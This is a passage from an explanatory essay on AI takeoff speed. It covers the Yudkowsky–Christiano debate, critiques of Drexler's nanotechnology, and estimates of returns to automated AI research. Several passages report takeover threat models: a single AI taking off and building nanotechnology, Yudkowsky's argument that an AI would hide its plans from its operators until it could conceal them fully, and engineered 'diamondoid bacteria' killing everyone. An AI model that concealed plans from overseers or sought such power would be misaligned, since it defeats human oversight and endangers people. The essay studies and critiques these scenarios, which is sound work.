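| Below one | Each further gain requires vastly more work than the last. | Self-improvement fizzles out, and AI may not even pay for itself. |
| Slightly above one | World growth has been roughly exponential, and one AI adds little to the work of billions of people. | Growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy. |
| Well above one, and fast | An AI can improve the mind that does the research, which people never could. | A single AI takes off and soon develops nanotechnology. |

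In the first case, performance might grow only with the logarithm of the work. With a base-10 logarithm, a million units of work would produce six units of improvement. If the AI then added those six units to the work, it would gain less than three millionths of a unit more.

For the third case, Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it did to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted this was a drastic simplification. The comparison is some evidence against the first case, because better minds did not become impossibly hard to find, but it does not show how hard the next improvement would be for a human programmer or an AI.

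Yudkowsky attributed the second case roughly to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. They also disagreed about how widely the new wealth would be shared, which a single number for growth doesn't show. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, whether one company owns all the new wealth or a million companies share it. Hanson could therefore accept extremely fast growth and still reject Yudkowsky's scenario.

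### How fast a slow takeoff can be

Later writers defined takeoff speed in several ways, two of which were compared by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Christiano instead calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

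Since the world economy grows by only a few per cent a year, even the four-year doubling would be extraordinary. It requires average growth of about 19 per cent. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains how little warning this could give. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for human work and that its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the figures around the time when AI catches up are:

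| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this sequence qualifies as a slow takeoff. But the economy would look normal in year 1 and be doubling annually four years later.

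The researcher Tom Davidson produced a more detailed model of a gradual takeoff. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. The article compares this to the slopes of Mount Everest, which have no sudden jumps but are still dangerously steep.

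Christiano argued that slow takeoff, in his sense, makes AI transform the world sooner, because weaker systems have large effects before the most powerful ones arrive. Yudkowsky disliked this framing because he expected economic growth to stay near 5 per cent until an AI suddenly killed everyone, so growth figures would never reflect the change he feared. He argued that regulations would keep earlier AI systems from building houses or selling new medicines but would not stop an AI that ignored the law. Cotra answered that much of the economy, including chip design, manufacturing and shipping, faces fewer such barriers.

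### How often technology jumps

Christiano's view rests partly on the claim that important technologies seldom appear at full strength. AI Impacts tested a version of this claim in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which collected historical data on 37 measures of technological performance, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. It expressed each advance as the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If a measure had been rising by one unit a year, a sudden jump of 100 units counted as 100 years of progress.

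Researchers studying sudden technological progress found ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its previous trend on at least one measure. These included the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and a ceramic that became superconducting at unusually high temperatures in the 1980s. Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but they do happen. The ten events do not give a reliable rate for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps. Not every jump had large effects. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far bigger than any earlier ship but failed commercially as a passenger liner.

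Christiano used a similar measure for the board game Go. He estimated that programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The version of AlphaZero that DeepMind reported in 2017 was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. That was sixteen years' progress in five, which put it eleven years ahead of the trend. After allowing for faster hardware and unreliable ratings, he first put the lead at about five years, but settled on ten as he went through the figures. Yudkowsky reasonably treated this as a large jump, but Christiano thought it a poor guide to AI in general, because few people had worked on Go programs before DeepMind put a large team and a lot of computing power into the problem.

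Christiano called this a difference between an innovation and an industry. A new idea can bring a sudden gain while few people are working on it, but it usually has little effect at that stage. By the time it matters economically, many companies are improving it, and the easy gains are gone. He expected AI to develop like computers, aircraft or solar panels. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme exception he considered plausible, and even they took years and tens of billions of dollars.

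In a later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger questioned how much we can learn from history here. The fact that most past inventions started small does not settle whether an algorithm exists that does science as well as a person without enormous computing power. History is more useful for judging whether companies would find a weak form of such an algorithm first.

### Drexler's alternative to a self-improving agent

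Drexler, whose work had inspired the nanotechnology half of the early scenario, later argued against its picture of AI. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services. One system might translate text, another design machine parts and a third check the designs. Each would have a limited task, time and resources. Such a collection could eventually do any work people can do, without containing a single mind with its own goals in the world.

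Drexler accepted that AI could speed up its own development. AI research already consists of many separate tasks, such as proposing designs, writing code, running training and testing the results, and companies can automate these one by one. This may make progress very fast, but the improvement happens across the whole research system, and people still decide what to build. No individual program needs to rewrite itself or want to become more powerful. Drexler therefore accepted much of the early argument's first two steps but rejected the single AI in the third.

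Drexler usefully corrects the assumption that self-improvement requires a "self". His proposal is weaker on demand, because a customer who has to give separate instructions to twenty services may prefer one system that takes a goal and does the rest, and companies now sell AI agents for this purpose. Drexler recognised that people could build agents and misuse AI services. His proposal describes a safer way to develop AI, but does not show that competing companies will keep to it.

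### The AI just before the dangerous one

In 2021 Christiano gave an argument for expecting warning before a fast takeoff. If some AI can take off in two hours without human help, an earlier and weaker AI could have done it in two years. That earlier AI, or the people using it, would already have changed the world. He guessed that the time an AI needs for takeoff might halve every year. Two years is about thirteen halvings from two hours, so at that rate the slower system would come about thirteen years before the faster one.

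Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system must come first, but thought the gap might be shorter than two years. He returned to the example of a nuclear reactor, where a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001 differ very little but only the second produces a growing reaction. In the same way, a small improvement could take an AI from gains that die out to gains that build on one another. He thought an AI that was mediocre at self-improvement might come only a month, or possibly an hour, before one that was great at it.

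He also denied that a system with 95 per cent of the technology must have 10 per cent of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, no currency with most of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. He argued that an AI would wait to act until it could hide all of its plans from its operators, not just 95 per cent of them, so people watching it might see no difference until it was too late.

Christiano expected AI to take over AI research when it could do the work about as fast as people. If human research had been doubling AI's ability every year until then, the next doubling might take six months and the one after it three. This resembles Yudkowsky's old calculation about chips, and progress becomes very fast at the end, but it begins at the speed of ordinary research. To get straight to a doubling time of seconds, AI would have to contribute almost nothing for years and then suddenly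 overtake everyone.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less than their language suggested. Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had previously allowed for a gap of a couple of years between subhuman and superhuman AI, which was roughly what Christiano expected. Christiano accepted that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI in research and then changed their minds. Yudkowsky accepted that AI might develop through many small, profitable improvements, though he still expected everyone to die in that case.

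### The forecasts so far

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit for past surprises without saying in advance what would surprise him. After much searching, they found one testable disagreement, which Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent.

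Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when Google and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result revealed little about progress, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The sixth, which neither system solved, was much harder. By Christiano's own scoring, a forecaster who gave an event twice the probability as another did deserves twice the relative weight when it happens. He warned that the question had little to do with smooth progress in crowded industries, since few people had invested in automated mathematics. Before the contest, he commented on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that public progress in the field was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

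Some of Christiano's economic forecasts from 2021 also failed. He thought competitors would drive down the chip designer Nvidia's very high prices, and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Over the next two years, Nvidia's share price roughly doubled, while that of TSMC, the chip manufacturer he had chosen for comparison, fell. A strong lead can evidently last for years even in an industry that attracts huge investment.

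Christiano guessed that income from OpenAI's Codex, an early program for writing code, would quickly reach some amount under $10 million a year and then double annually. Four doublings would have brought it to at most $160 million a year. By late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code and the code editor Cursor were each earning about a billion dollars a year. Christiano badly underestimated the growth, but it came through a series of improving products from competing companies, as his general view implied. Almost no result could have counted against Yudkowsky, who had said that he would not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two.

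Investment fits Christiano's view more clearly. He expected spending on AI to grow from around $10 billion a year to trillions, with revenues to match, before AI could transform the world by itself. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Annual spending on AI data centres has since reached hundreds of billions of dollars. That is still less than Christiano forecast, but far more than a small group working on an overlooked idea would need.

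### The path of 2001 and the path taken

The early writers had imagined a very different kind of project:

| | Expected around 2001 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | One small team with unusual insight | Several large companies using similar methods |
| Source of ability | Code that programmers design and the AI can understand | Billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training, which nobody can fully interpret |
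| Hardware | Perhaps less computing power than a human brain | Data centres full of specialised chips |
| Money | A small private budget | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year across the industry |
| Competitors | Far behind, or unaware of the right approach | Often only months behind |

This history most weakens the idea that a small team could get far ahead unnoticed. Google and OpenAI got the same score on the same Olympiad problems in the same month. Researchers move between companies, publish some of their methods and learn from one another's products, much as Hanson expected.

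It also weakens the argument for a takeoff in hours, which assumed that a seed AI could run each rewritten program immediately. A language model can edit the code that trains its successor, but the training itself can take weeks or months on thousands of chips. Other changes, such as giving a model better tools, are faster and might matter more as AI improves. Still, the early writers had no reason to expect that building each new AI would need so much computation.

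However, large data centres could make a sudden jump bigger. Yudkowsky's 1998 argument about spare computing power still applies, and companies now have vastly more hardware than he imagined for the first seed AI. If an AI found a much more efficient design, it could run far more copies of itself on the same machines.

Heavy investment does not guarantee that companies are already exploring the right approach. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that the Wright brothers' aircraft and the first atomic reactor were unusual prototypes within much larger fields. Even if companies spent a trillion dollars on language models, there could still be a cheaper and more powerful design that few people had tried.

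Close competition prevents one company from taking over only if the takeoff lasts longer than that company's lead. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If takeoff lasts three years, its competitors will go through most of the same stages before the leader finishes. If it lasts two weeks, the leader will finish more than two months before its competitors begin.

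## The case against molecular nanotechnology, and the replies

An AI project that got months ahead of its competitors would still need a way to turn that lead into power over the physical world. The early writers counted on Drexler's assemblers for this, and most of them took his physics on trust, but many scientists were skeptical. The most prominent critic was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. Smalley shared Drexler's hopes for nanotechnology and campaigned for public funding for it, but he thought assemblers were physically impossible.

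### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley (2001) argued against molecular nanotechnology in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published the same month as Drexler's article in *Scientific American*. He asked how soon people would see Drexler's tiny robots and answered "never".

Smalley argued that a machine inserting one atom would disturb all its neighbours, because the electrons that hold an atom in place respond to the exact position of every other atom nearby. He concluded that the machine would need another arm to control each neighbour. By his count, an ordinary reaction involves between five and fifteen atoms in a space about a nanometre across. The arms are also made of atoms, so their tips could not be small enough for fifteen to fit in that space. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which the atom would bond to the arm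 carrying it, so the arm would often be unable to release it in the right place.

Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it with three further letters as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against "molecular assemblers"* (2003). His assembler would position a whole reactive molecule, and bonds already hold the atoms within that molecule in place. Freitas and Merkle added in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other. Researchers had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose needle is fine enough to sense and move single atoms.

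Freitas and Merkle also pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins from amino acids the cell has already made. Its products are atomically precise, although it never handles atoms one by one. The ribosome refutes the fat fingers argument as a general law, since one working molecular assembler is enough to show that such machines can exist. It is a weaker answer to the sticky fingers problem, because it works with a narrow set of building blocks that suit it, while Drexler needed tools that could grip and release far more reactive pieces. Freitas and Merkle reasonably replied that the failure of some reactions doesn't rule out others, but researchers still had to find reactions that would work.

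### Enzymes, water and vacuum

In his first reply to Drexler, Smalley accepted that an assembler might work without fingers and asked what it would use instead. Drexler had compared assemblers to enzymes and ribosomes, so Smalley asked where the enzymes would come from, and how the machine would detect a damaged one and replace it. He also claimed that enzymes work only in water, and that a water-based machine could not make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. He therefore did not see how it could build a laser or a computer memory.

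Drexler answered that his factories would use mechanosynthesis, the forming of chemical bonds by positional assembly, and would contain no enzymes. A machine could hold two molecules at the best angle while they collided repeatedly, and could keep them away from anything else they might react with. For "suitably chosen reactants", he expected each device to perform a million operations a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

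Smalley thought that this missed the difficulty. He wrote that pushing two molecules together does not make the right reaction happen, any more than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love. An arm that holds a molecule controls at most six quantities, three for its position and three for its orientation, but fifteen atoms have 45 position coordinates. The forces between the atoms determine the other 39 and may lead to the wrong product. Smalley suspected that an arm could reliably perform only "a very, very short list" of reactions.

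Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that many also work in organic solvents. Manufacturers also grow diamond and semiconductors from gases, without enzymes or water. But those processes make films and crystals, which is much simpler than building a machine with every part in a chosen place.

Smalley's question about the list was much better, and Drexler did not really answer it. He referred Smalley to the calculations in *Nanosystems*, but the phrase "suitably chosen" is justified only if suitable reactants exist for every step. A self-copying assembler needs reactions that can build all its parts, including the tips that perform them. A complete set might need only twenty reliable reactions, but nobody had demonstrated one, and even a thousand reactions would be useless if an essential step were missing.

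Smalley also claimed more than he had shown. To prove that assemblers are impossible, he would have had to rule out every possible set of reactions, and he did not examine even one in detail. Instead, he wrote that Drexler, by failing to provide a working strategy, had implicitly admitted that the idea could not work. Drexler had ended his open letter with a remark of Smalley's own that describes both men's positions quite well: scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

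### Soft machines and hard ones

The British physicist Richard Jones made a more modest objection, which is harder to dismiss for that reason. In his 2004 book *Soft Machines*, he argued that designs borrowed from ordinary engineering are poorly suited to the molecular scale. Molecules at room temperature constantly shake and collide, which physicists call Brownian motion. Small parts also have a lot of surface for their volume, so surface forces tend to make them stick together. Living cells use both effects, letting molecules drift to where they are needed and using sticky patches to join the right parts. Jones expected the best artificial nanomachines to be soft and wet, like cells.

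The stiffness of a part determines how far it shakes. The typical displacement is

x = √(kT / s),

where s is the stiffness and kT, the thermal energy, is about 4 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.02 nanometres. At 0.1 newtons per metre it shakes by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. An arm that floppy could not reliably choose between one atom and the next.

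This is why Drexler wanted diamond-like materials. His designs try to overcome Brownian motion with stiffness, so it is unfair to say he ignored it. But so far people can make only soft molecular machines, and it is unclear how they would use them to build stiff ones. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) describes a device that Drexler had in mind for the early stages, a kind of molecular 3D printer that works in liquid. It would uncover chosen sites on a surface, and drifting molecules would bind there. Its moving head could take steps of about a nanometre, but its parts would be too flexible to position small molecules accurately.

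Jones agreed with Drexler that the soft route was the more promising way to start. But he told Open Philanthropy that he did not see how anybody would get from soft machines to hard ones, though he could not rule it out. Yudkowsky's protein route depends on this transition. An AI that had solved protein folding would have its first soft tools, but it would still need to find the chemistry that leads from them to rigid machines.

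### Factories without free-roaming replicators

By 2003 Drexler was also describing a different end product. The nanofactory in his letters to Smalley is the desktop system of *Nanosystems*, with its arms fixed in place, whereas *Engines of Creation* had made readers think of swarms of tiny assemblers, each able to copy itself.

Drexler and Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, developed this idea in a 2004 paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". They argued that a productive factory does not need any machine that can move about, feed on natural materials or evolve, and that governments should prohibit such machines. They expected the greater danger to be the use of nanofactories to make weapons.

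The new factory design partly answers Smalley's questions about how a tiny robot could find its own materials, detect errors and repair itself. A factory can receive purified chemicals, take instructions from a computer, and use spare devices to replace those that fail. The chemical problem remains, because the smallest devices still have to perform mechanosynthesis.

The change makes less difference to the AI scenario than it might seem. Output can still double repeatedly if factories make more factories. People could find a stationary factory more easily than a swarm and cut off its supplies, but an AI trying to be independent would have a reason to design machines without that weakness. Drexler and Phoenix both thought free-roaming replicators were physically possible, and denied only that anyone would make them by accident.

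### What the reviewers concluded

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed nanotechnology for the British government in 2004. They reported finding no evidence in peer-reviewed journals that such machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or in industry. But Open Philanthropy found that only two pages of the report dealt with the subject. Those pages cited the letters between Drexler and Smalley, the paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. The academies described the state of the literature but didn't check Drexler's calculations.

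The US Congress asked for a review that covered the question directly, and the National Research Council gave it four pages in *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee did not identify a specific error in Drexler's calculations, but would not rely on them to predict what future factories could do. It concluded that such systems' range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time."

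The range of reactions an assembler can carry out determines whether it can copy itself at all. Its speed and error rate determine how long copying takes, and its efficiency determines how much heat copying produces. If nobody can predict these quantities, Drexler's seventeen-minute copying time is an estimate for one imagined design and cannot be used as a forecast. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

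Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, briefly reviewed the subject in 2015 and found no scientific consensus. The review relied mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler and Phoenix. Most thought that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was plausible in principle. Drexler and Phoenix believed that developing it might take less than ten years, given a lot of money and agreement on how to proceed, while the other three expected it to take longer. Neither the money nor the agreement existed, so the absence of nanofactories ten years later does not refute Drexler and Phoenix's estimate.

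Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would enlarge the field considerably. That is $15 million a year, or one per cent of the more than $1.5 billion the United States was then spending annually on nanotechnology of all kinds. Drexler blamed the slow progress on doubts about feasibility, while Jones blamed the difficulty of the science. The effort was small, and *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, also notes how little investment the technology attracts.

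The people Open Philanthropy interviewed also thought dangerous abilities were very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless a government ran a secret project. But they were thinking of human researchers, who publish their results and need years to move from one stage to the next. An AI doing the research in private would be more like the secret government project.

### What laboratories have built

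Freitas and Merkle tried to turn the theory into a working machine. In 2004 they suggested that the first assembler might arrive between 2015 and 2019. They got these dates by adding 45 years, the time between the first hand-operated mechanical replicator and the first automatic one, to the dates in the early 1970s when biologists put together a living amoeba from parts of others. One interval from a very different technology is a poor basis for a forecast, and no assembler appeared.

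The collaboration they led planned to have many mechanosynthesis tools working in parallel by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal investigated what became of it and found a series of competent theoretical papers but only one experimental team.

One of the papers studied a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Bringing the pair down was easy, because bonding to the surface released about three electronvolts. Pulling the tool away was harder, because leaving the pair behind took about five electronvolts and picking it up again took less. In the simulation, the best version of the tool failed four times out of five. At that rate, the chance of placing ten pairs in a row is about one in ten million. The theorists later reported that a more advanced simulation of the same tool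 succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

This is Smalley's sticky fingers problem in a specific design. A different tip or surface may solve it, but Drexler had been too quick to treat it as a distraction. The theorists also found that two tools would fuse if their carbon pairs touched, and that a tool could ruin itself by pulling hydrogen off its neighbour. A factory would have to keep enormous numbers of these tools close together without letting them touch.

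The experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, started in 2008 and never got as far as testing the tool or placing a carbon atom on diamond. Experimenters need a clear image of the surface to see whether a reaction has worked, but after ten months the team had only a few blurred images of diamond. The tip of the microscope loses its shape during use. On silicon, an experimenter can restore it by pushing it gently into the surface, but diamond is too hard for this, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a metal sample for repair and then back. Moriarty's team switched to silicon and used a tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch on the surface.

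Other groups got further with different methods. In 1990 IBM researchers spelled the company's name by sliding xenon atoms across a surface, and in 2003 another team moved chosen silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. Chemists have built "nanocars" with molecular wheels, though the fastest covered only 300 nanometres an hour. A British team made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, carries it to a new position and releases it. Changes in the acidity of the liquid around it drive the arm. With DNA origami, researchers design DNA strands that fold themselves into boxes, flasks and simple machines, and one group used such a device against tumours in mice.

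Most of the more complicated devices assemble themselves in liquid, as Jones expected. The microscopes place atoms more precisely but build almost nothing. Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used scanning probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, likewise describe the technology as being in its early stages, with uses mostly in specialised fields. The distance from these results to the targets in *Nanosystems* is very large:

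| | What Drexler's factory would do | Nearest achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Place reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres | Microscope tips move single atoms, mostly across flat surfaces |
| Speed | More than a million operations a second for each device | A bacterial ribosome adds roughly twenty amino acids a second |
| Scale | Build a one-kilogram object in under three hours | Microscope tips had built no simple three-dimensional structure by 2023 |
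| Reliability | Match the switching of a computer | Ribosomes make about one mistake in several thousand steps |
| Growth | Double the stock of factories in under three hours | Only living cells copy themselves from simple chemicals |

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each device placed a million atoms a second, the factory would need 5 × 10^15 devices to meet the target. Errors matter just as much. Even if only one atom in ten thousand were misplaced, a machine of a billion atoms would contain 100,000 mistakes. Cells cope with errors because they constantly destroy and replace faulty proteins. A rigid machine would need far greater accuracy, or a similar way to replace bad parts.

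Titotal guessed that nanofactories would take at least another sixty years at the 2023 rate of research, if they ever worked. The diamond project stalled at its first experiment, which is strong evidence for a long wait at that rate but weaker evidence about what a much larger effort could do, with or without AI.

### From diamond machines to living cells

Advocates of the AI scenario have since changed their example. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky imagined an AI that builds "diamondoid bacteria", which multiply using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Titotal traced the phrase to Yudkowsky. Mainstream chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of small, cage-shaped hydrocarbons, but nanotechnology advocates use it for almost any stiff material.

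Yudkowsky replied that he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the older word made people worry that there was no known way to build diamond. Covalent bonds are the strong bonds that atoms form by sharing electrons. Titotal objected that ordinary bacteria are full of them, so the new name does not describe anything new.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares gave a fuller answer in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that self-copying factories already exist. Algae are a few thousandths of a millimetre across, run on sunlight, and often double in number in ten to twenty hours. Their ribosomes can make a huge variety of proteins from genetic instructions, and proteins can produce other materials, such as bone and wood. They conclude that an AI could start with ribosomes,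 use them to make better tools, and eventually make machines that build with stronger materials.

An obvious objection is that evolution has had billions of years to produce molecular nanotechnology and has not. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat Yudkowsky's old point that evolution keeps only changes that help immediately, and an arm for placing atoms would be useless until it was complete. They also think evolution favours weak materials. A protein is a chain that folds into shape, and the forces that keep it folded are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. A small mutation can therefore change a protein without ruining it, but the protein is much weaker than it could be.

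Yudkowsky and Soares use Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell to show how much room there might be for improvement. The cell would be a diamond-like pressure tank about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Nobody knows how to build one. The calculation shows that stronger materials would help with this particular job, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the exact design might not work.

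Their point about weak forces is true of how proteins fold, but it can easily mislead. Strong covalent bonds hold the chain itself together, as they acknowledge in a note, and some proteins also have covalent links between different parts of the chain. Folding depends largely on hydrogen bonds, which are weaker than covalent bonds but stronger than the "static cling" they describe. A material's strength also depends on the number and arrangement of its bonds, which is why wood and bone can be tough.

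Weak bonds are also useful in a machine that has to let go of things. An enzyme holds its molecules loosely, helps them react and releases the product. The diamond tool failed in simulation because it held its carbon atoms too tightly. A designer who replaced every weak bond with a strong one would get a harder material but worsen the sticky fingers problem.

The argument from biology refutes the claims that molecular machines cannot work amid thermal motion and that a tiny factory cannot copy itself from common materials. It also supports Drexler's growth rate, because the fastest strain of algae that Yudkowsky and Soares mention doubles in just over two hours, which meets the target in *Nanosystems*.

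A ribosome only joins amino acids together, and no known organism grows a computer chip or a steel beam, so the example of the ribosome does not show that such a machine could make whatever an AI wanted. In 2003 Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but he objected that they could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology". To get past that limit, the AI would have to move from soft machines to hard ones, a transition that Jones found unclear. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the products of ribosomes could make the first harder tools, but they do not describe a sequence of reactions that would do it.

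Without diamond, the proposal also loses some of its original power. One reader of titotal's critique pointed out that Drexler's machines would work predictably, one exact step after another, because they are stiff. Without that stiffness, molecules have to drift into place, each step succeeds only some of the time, and the system needs other machinery for repair and recycling. Such a system would be much closer to a living cell than to a factory that can make anything. It might still be dangerous, since an engineered microbe could kill people without being able to build computers.

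The two sides now disagree fairly little about what is physically possible. Titotal gave a probability above 95 per cent that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria could exist, and at most 10 per cent that a diamond-based nanofactory could. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a technology can be physically possible but beyond the reach of the first superhuman AIs. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could develop the technology, because they think the problem mostly requires thought and relatively little testing. Titotal thinks experiments would take most of the time.

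## Does AI self-improvement speed itself up?

In 1998 Yudkowsky argued that an AI would take off if each gain in its ability led to another at least as large, but he had no way to tell whether an AI would meet this condition. Economists and AI researchers have since expressed the condition as a number they can estimate from past research. Most of their work concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems research AI algorithms and progress accelerates while the stock of computer chips stays fixed.

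### When progress accelerates

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up research. But each improvement uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas tend to be harder to find. The outcome depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of useful work AI can do on a given stock of chips. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

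Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling software efficiency also doubles the research labour. Suppose too that researchers working in parallel never duplicate one another's work. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient. A single doubling of efficiency therefore requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, and each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers do that work, so they finish it in about 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the whole series takes

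1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + … ≈ 3.4 years.

If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much work as the last. Even with twice as many researchers, it takes about 1.35 times as long, so software keeps improving but ever more slowly. A thousandfold improvement (about ten doublings) takes 3.3 years when r is 2 and more than fifty years when r is 0.7.

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the whole series, if the first doubling takes a year |
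|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | No end |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | No end |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | 3.4 years |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times | 0.61 times | 2.5 years |

In Yudkowsky's old calculation about chips, each doubling took half as long as the last. That is the extreme case in which ideas never get harder to find and r is infinite.

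Real researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number might speed up progress by only 41 per cent. The dividing line for r stays at 1 if the estimate of r already allows for this duplication, but the acceleration is weaker. With r at 2, each doubling then takes 0.84 times as long as the one before, and the whole series of doublings takes 6.3 years instead of 3.4.

The doublings can't continue forever, because every task needs some minimum amount of computation and a chip can perform only so many operations a second. If software can become at most a thousand times as efficient, r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, progress stops after ten doublings. The tenth takes sixteen days, and without the limit all the later ones together would have taken another 39 days. The limit therefore hardly changes the length of the takeoff, but it largely determines how capable the AI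 is at the end. In practice r would probably fall as researchers approached the limit, so progress would slow down before it stopped.

After that, AI could improve further only with better chips or more of them. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat these as separate feedback loops because they involve designing hardware and building factories.

### Estimates from past research

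Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that software efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. Because the two rates are so close, the resulting estimate of r is 1.07, just above 1.

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, also collected earlier estimates. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) arrived at a range of 1 to 4 in Forethought's paper on whether automated research would cause a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a central value of 1.2 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied language models and image-recognition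 programs.

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency gains in several fields of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
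| Tadepalli | Mostly the computation AI needs to answer science questions | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which favours acceleration, but four of the six ranges extend well below 1. At the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, each doubling takes 0.61 times as long as the last, while at the bottom it takes 2.8 times as long and automated research soon becomes very slow.

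Davidson and Houlden also estimated how much a software intelligence explosion would speed up AI progress. Their model includes the jump in speed when AI first takes over the research, and the distance to the limits of software. They guessed that there was about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. They called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. Although they take an intelligence explosion seriously, their forecasts describe several years of progress in one year, not a takeoff in weeks or hours.

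### The dispute over computing power

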